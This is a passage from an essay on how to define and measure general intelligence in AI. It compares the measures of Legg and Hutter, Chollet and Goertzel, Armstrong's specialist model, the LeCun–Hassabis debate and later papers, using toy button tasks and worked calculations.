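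This is a fair complaint about the phrase, but I don't think it affects the formula. In the formula, an agent is a rule for choosing actions. Losing its legs changes only the environment, which determines what happens after the agent sends the command "step forward". The score covers all computable environments, including those where that command does nothing, so it stays the same. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), by contrast, ascribes intelligence only to an agent in a context. On that view, calling an agent intelligent is shorthand for calling it intelligent in a particular setting, and a score for the agent alone would make little sense.

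### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet objects that skill at any number of tasks isn't intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his 2019 definition, which equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency". Developers can produce skill without this efficiency by building in the solution or supplying unlimited practice. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2. But within days of its public release, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

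Chollet's measure corrects for both shortcuts. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{G}{P + E},$$

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen set of tasks. The three letters are fractions of the task's shortest adequate solution, measured by Kolmogorov complexity:

- $P$, for priors, is the fraction that the system already contains before training.
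- $E$, for experience, is the relevant new information that training supplies. If the system fails to absorb something and needs it again, it counts again, so $E$ can exceed 1.
- $G$, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction still missing if one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

The untrained system already supplies the fraction $P$, so $G$ can be at most $1-P$, apart from the usual constant. Here are four systems that all reach the same skill at the same task, with made-up numbers:

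| | $P$ | $E$ | $G$ | $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Learner that needs everything three times | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| System with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| System with the whole solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Chollet's measure, a program that stores the solution to every task on a list scores zero, however long the list is. A bundle of narrow programs and a chess computer that can't learn also score zero. The measure therefore distinguishes the stored table from a learner that performs equally well, which Legg and Hutter's measure can't do.

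The two measures are closer than this suggests. Legg and Hutter's score already penalises slow learning, because an agent misses reward while it learns. The score gives full credit for built-in knowledge, but an agent can't succeed at both button tasks without learning.

Under Chollet's formula, the simplest tasks, such as "up pays", add nothing to any system's intelligence. The simplest program that does perfectly in training on "up pays" is "always press up", and it also does perfectly afterwards, so the task requires no generalisation and $G$ is zero. A button task counts only if something changes after training. Suppose a lamp marks the rewarded button, and during training it is always above "up". If the lamp later moves, "always press up" fails, and the system needs the longer program "press the button under the lamp".

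The fractions $P$ and $G$ are also least reliable for tasks like these, because changing the reference machine can alter the length of a very short solution by a large proportion.

Chollet gives good reasons not to treat success at simple tasks as sufficient. Failing at "up pays" also doesn't directly lower a system's score under his formula. But a system that can't learn which button gives a reward is unlikely to learn the version with the lamp, or many of the other tasks that the formula does count.

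### Tasks that no human meets

Chollet also limits the set of tasks. Each task's contribution depends on the value someone assigns it. To evaluate human-like intelligence, he would assign no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. People's bodies can do much that evolution never selected for, such as climbing Everest or playing basketball, but they would be useless on Venus.

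One of his examples shows how little human ability has to do with program length. When people look for the shortest route through a small number of points, they come close to the best answer. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than the very crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. A program that sets one of these tasks needs only a small change to set the other, so their complexities differ by at most a few bits and the Solomonoff prior gives them similar weights. People are probably better at finding short routes because it resembles ordinary navigation.

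If nobody values long routes, a system's ability to find the longest one has no effect on its score on Chollet's measure. A system could therefore fail at countless short, easy tasks and still score highly, provided people have no use for those tasks. This counts against requiring competence at simple tasks, if "simple" means having a short description.

Chollet defends the restriction to human-relevant tasks by arguing that they are the only ones we can currently assess meaningfully. Legg and Hutter, however, wanted to compare people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies, whose senses and surroundings have little in common. They also considered a scale relative to humans unsuitable for machines, since some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Chollet's restriction makes sense for building human-like systems, but we can't use it to tell which of two very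 alien systems is more general.

Goldfeder and colleagues share Chollet's emphasis on learning but reject his human benchmark. Systems that improve by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them, and there are many useful tasks that people can't do at all.

### Measuring breadth apart from ability

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, left the choice of tasks open by replacing the Solomonoff prior with any distribution over environments and goals that fits the world in question. He called an agent's expected success under such a distribution its "pragmatic general intelligence". A second version divides each success by the computing resources used to achieve it. Goertzel also proposed a separate measure of how general an agent is.

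*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) sets out such a measure under the name "intellectual breadth", and describes it as largely independent of ability. For each context, meaning an environment with a goal and a period of time, one takes the agent's success per unit of resources and multiplies it by the context's weight. Dividing each result by the total gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares:

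$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is zero if one context supplies everything, and largest if all contexts supply equal shares. With four equal shares it is 2 bits.

Dividing by the total removes the agent's overall level of ability from the measure. If four tasks have equal weights, an agent that earns 1 percent of the reward in each has the same breadth as an agent that earns all of it. An agent can also lose breadth by improving. If it earns half the reward in every task and then improves to the full reward in one, its breadth falls from 2 bits to 1.92.

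In the toy world with two button tasks, alternation and chess, the results are stranger. This table uses the Solomonoff weights from before and assumes that all three agents use equal resources:

| | Universal intelligence score | Breadth in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0.070 | 1.39 |
| Table learner | 0.127 | 1.27 |
| Two-step learner | 0.131 | 1.39 |

The chess specialist appears broader than the table learner, and as broad as the two-step learner, because it presses buttons at random outside chess and so does equally badly on every other task. Variance had the same defect as a measure of generality. Hernández-Orallo's measure avoids this defect by accounting for task difficulty.

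Goertzel's breadth can still be informative alongside a measure of ability. It would distinguish two equally successful agents if one got all its rewards from a single task and the other got them from many. But calculating it requires already having weights for the tasks, so it can't determine which tasks should count. It also gives no reason to leave out simple tasks, since whether they matter depends entirely on the weights.

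*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a less formal test. A narrow system typically needs people to reprogram or reconfigure it when its context or task changes slightly. The paper also describes unlimited generality as unlikely for any system with realistic resources, which raises the question of whether people are general enough to be called "general".

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

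In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called human generality an illusion and gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as adding that we seem general only because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to solve.

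Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain approximates a Turing machine, so in principle its architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

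Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors answered in a February 2026 paper that even if the brain does approximate a Turing machine, limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The critics are right that the Turing-machine argument proves too little. Given enough time, a short program that runs Levin's search can solve any problem whose solutions it can check. By Hassabis's criterion, that program would be as general as a person, even though it might take longer than the age of the universe to solve a moderately hard problem. His point about chess and aircraft is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory.

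But the sliver argument also can't be used to distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. It counts all possible problems equally, and by that count every finite system handles only a sliver of them. According to Fast Company, other researchers object that people are still generalists compared with calculators. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to weight problems, but neither side specifies weights. Legg and Hutter did specify them, but never worked out where people would rank.

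Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which don't apply to every unequal weighting of environments. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but the rule "stay with the button that gives reward" works in infinitely many versions of the button task and takes no more energy to learn for all of them than for one. The definition also doesn't demand strong ability in every environment, which even AIXI lacks.

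Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. They leave open what makes a task useful.

Measuring how fast a system learns still requires choosing tasks and deciding how much each one counts. Suppose one system learns card games in an hour and languages in 100 hours, while another needs 10 hours for either. If both kinds of task count equally, the second system is faster, averaging 10 hours to the first's 50.5. If card games come up twenty times as often as languages, the first is faster, averaging 5.7 hours.

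The case for specialisation is more convincing as advice to engineers than as an objection to treating generality as breadth. AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well partly because its designers worked on nothing else, and proponents of specialisation doubt that a system that also folds laundry could match it. Training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. This may be a reason to build specialists, but it doesn't make a specialist general. An adaptable system in the proponents' sense would also need to manage simple tasks, except those that are useful to no one.

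### One general ability or many specialists

Treating generality as breadth would be misleading if no single ability produced that breadth. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, Stuart Armstrong asks whether AI researchers had overestimated how feasible general intelligence is. By then, programs had mastered chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving on public roads, but none could do much else. Perhaps a generalist would always be far worse at any given task than a specialist.

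He illustrates this with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and defines a system's power as the product of its scores. Suppose that (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system is the most powerful. Now suppose that different specialists are hard to connect, and that merging (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5). The merged system has a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 that each specialist had alone.

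Armstrong chose these numbers to show what a world without effective generalists might look like, not to prove that we live in one. Even in that world, if the specialist's scientific ability dropped from 5 to 1, its power would fall to 500, half that of the all-rounder, and at 0 it would have no power at all. Armstrong suggests that the most effective AI might combine the bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one area. His model is stricter about complete failure than Legg and Hutter's score, which adds up results and so lets an agent make up for failing completely at one task by succeeding at others.

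Armstrong's evidence from AI's history is now dated. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes chatbots as more general than typical narrow AI, though arguably still much narrower than people. Armstrong also argued that people are poor generalists, since they would be hopeless at predicting a random complicated Turing machine. A commenter on his post pointed out that nothing with limited computing power could do that. Such machines are therefore of as little use as the factoring tasks for telling real agents apart.

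Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that people can specialise in chemical engineering or programming, although evolution never produced a species of chemical engineers. Dai argued that this would be hard to explain if a general intelligence that specialises were a poor way to master a field. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may go a long way, and that human societies took a very long time to accumulate their knowledge. Neither point matters much for simple tasks, which require only a little understanding.

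Commenters also discussed whether a general system would be one compact algorithm or an ensemble of narrow ones. One suspected that the nearest thing to general intelligence is a module for acquiring skills, which builds a specialised module for each domain. Another pointed out that the weighted majority algorithm already provides a simple way to combine predictors.

Suppose $N$ predictors each forecast the next bit of a sequence. Every predictor starts with one vote, the ensemble follows the majority, and a predictor loses half its voting weight whenever it is wrong. When the ensemble makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks to three quarters or less. After $M$ mistakes it is at most $N(3/4)^M$. If the best predictor has made $m$ mistakes, it still has a weight of $2^{-m}$, and the total can't be smaller than that. Hence

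$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.4\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

If the best of 1,000 predictors makes 10 mistakes, the ensemble makes at most 48, even if no one knows in advance which predictor is good.

An agent can be both a compact algorithm and an ensemble of specialists, because the algorithm can run the ensemble. AIXI is an extreme case, since a short formula describes its mixture of all computable environments. Goldfeder and colleagues regard models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as evidence for specialisation, but such a model counts as one broad agent under a measure of performance.

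The algorithm requires all the predictors to answer the same question. Armstrong asked how a program for social situations and a program for the stock market should work together. One participant gave the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between courting royalty, inspecting ships and testing his crew. Experts on each of these could not have told him how to divide it. This difficulty may well make broad competence at complex tasks hard. It matters much less for the button tasks, where an agent only has to try a button and see whether it gives a reward.

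### Breadth without a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat generality as breadth but reject a single score for it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight those goals and environments. A system whose intelligence is 3.56 under one model will get a very different score under another, equally plausible model.

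Even writers who rely heavily on the concept of general intelligence admit a similar problem. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but says it can't offer a way to quantify environments and challenges. Legg and Hutter did offer one, but it depends on the choice of reference machine, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint.

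Rejecting a single scale doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. In the toy world, the table learner stays ahead of the chess specialist even if changing the machine shifts every complexity by up to 17 bits in the specialist's favour. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", but they rule out a precise ranking of systems with very different strengths and weaknesses.

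Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice. Critics have concluded that such programs don't understand what they classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without making anyone doubt that people are intelligent. They conclude that sceptics can't justifiably use a bizarre failure at one task, or a small range of tasks, as evidence against a system's general intelligence.

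This conclusion is sound if "evidence" means proof, and the learner that could never press button 7 is a good example of a general agent with one absurd gap. But even one failure, like the wrong answer about coffee mugs, can be weak evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also covers only isolated failures. By their definition, an agent that failed at most simple tasks would be less general, because those tasks are part of the range.

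The strongest objection is that failing a simple task may reveal less about a machine than about a person. A person who couldn't learn which of two buttons gives a reward would almost certainly struggle with harder tasks too, but we know this from experience with people, which may not apply to machines.
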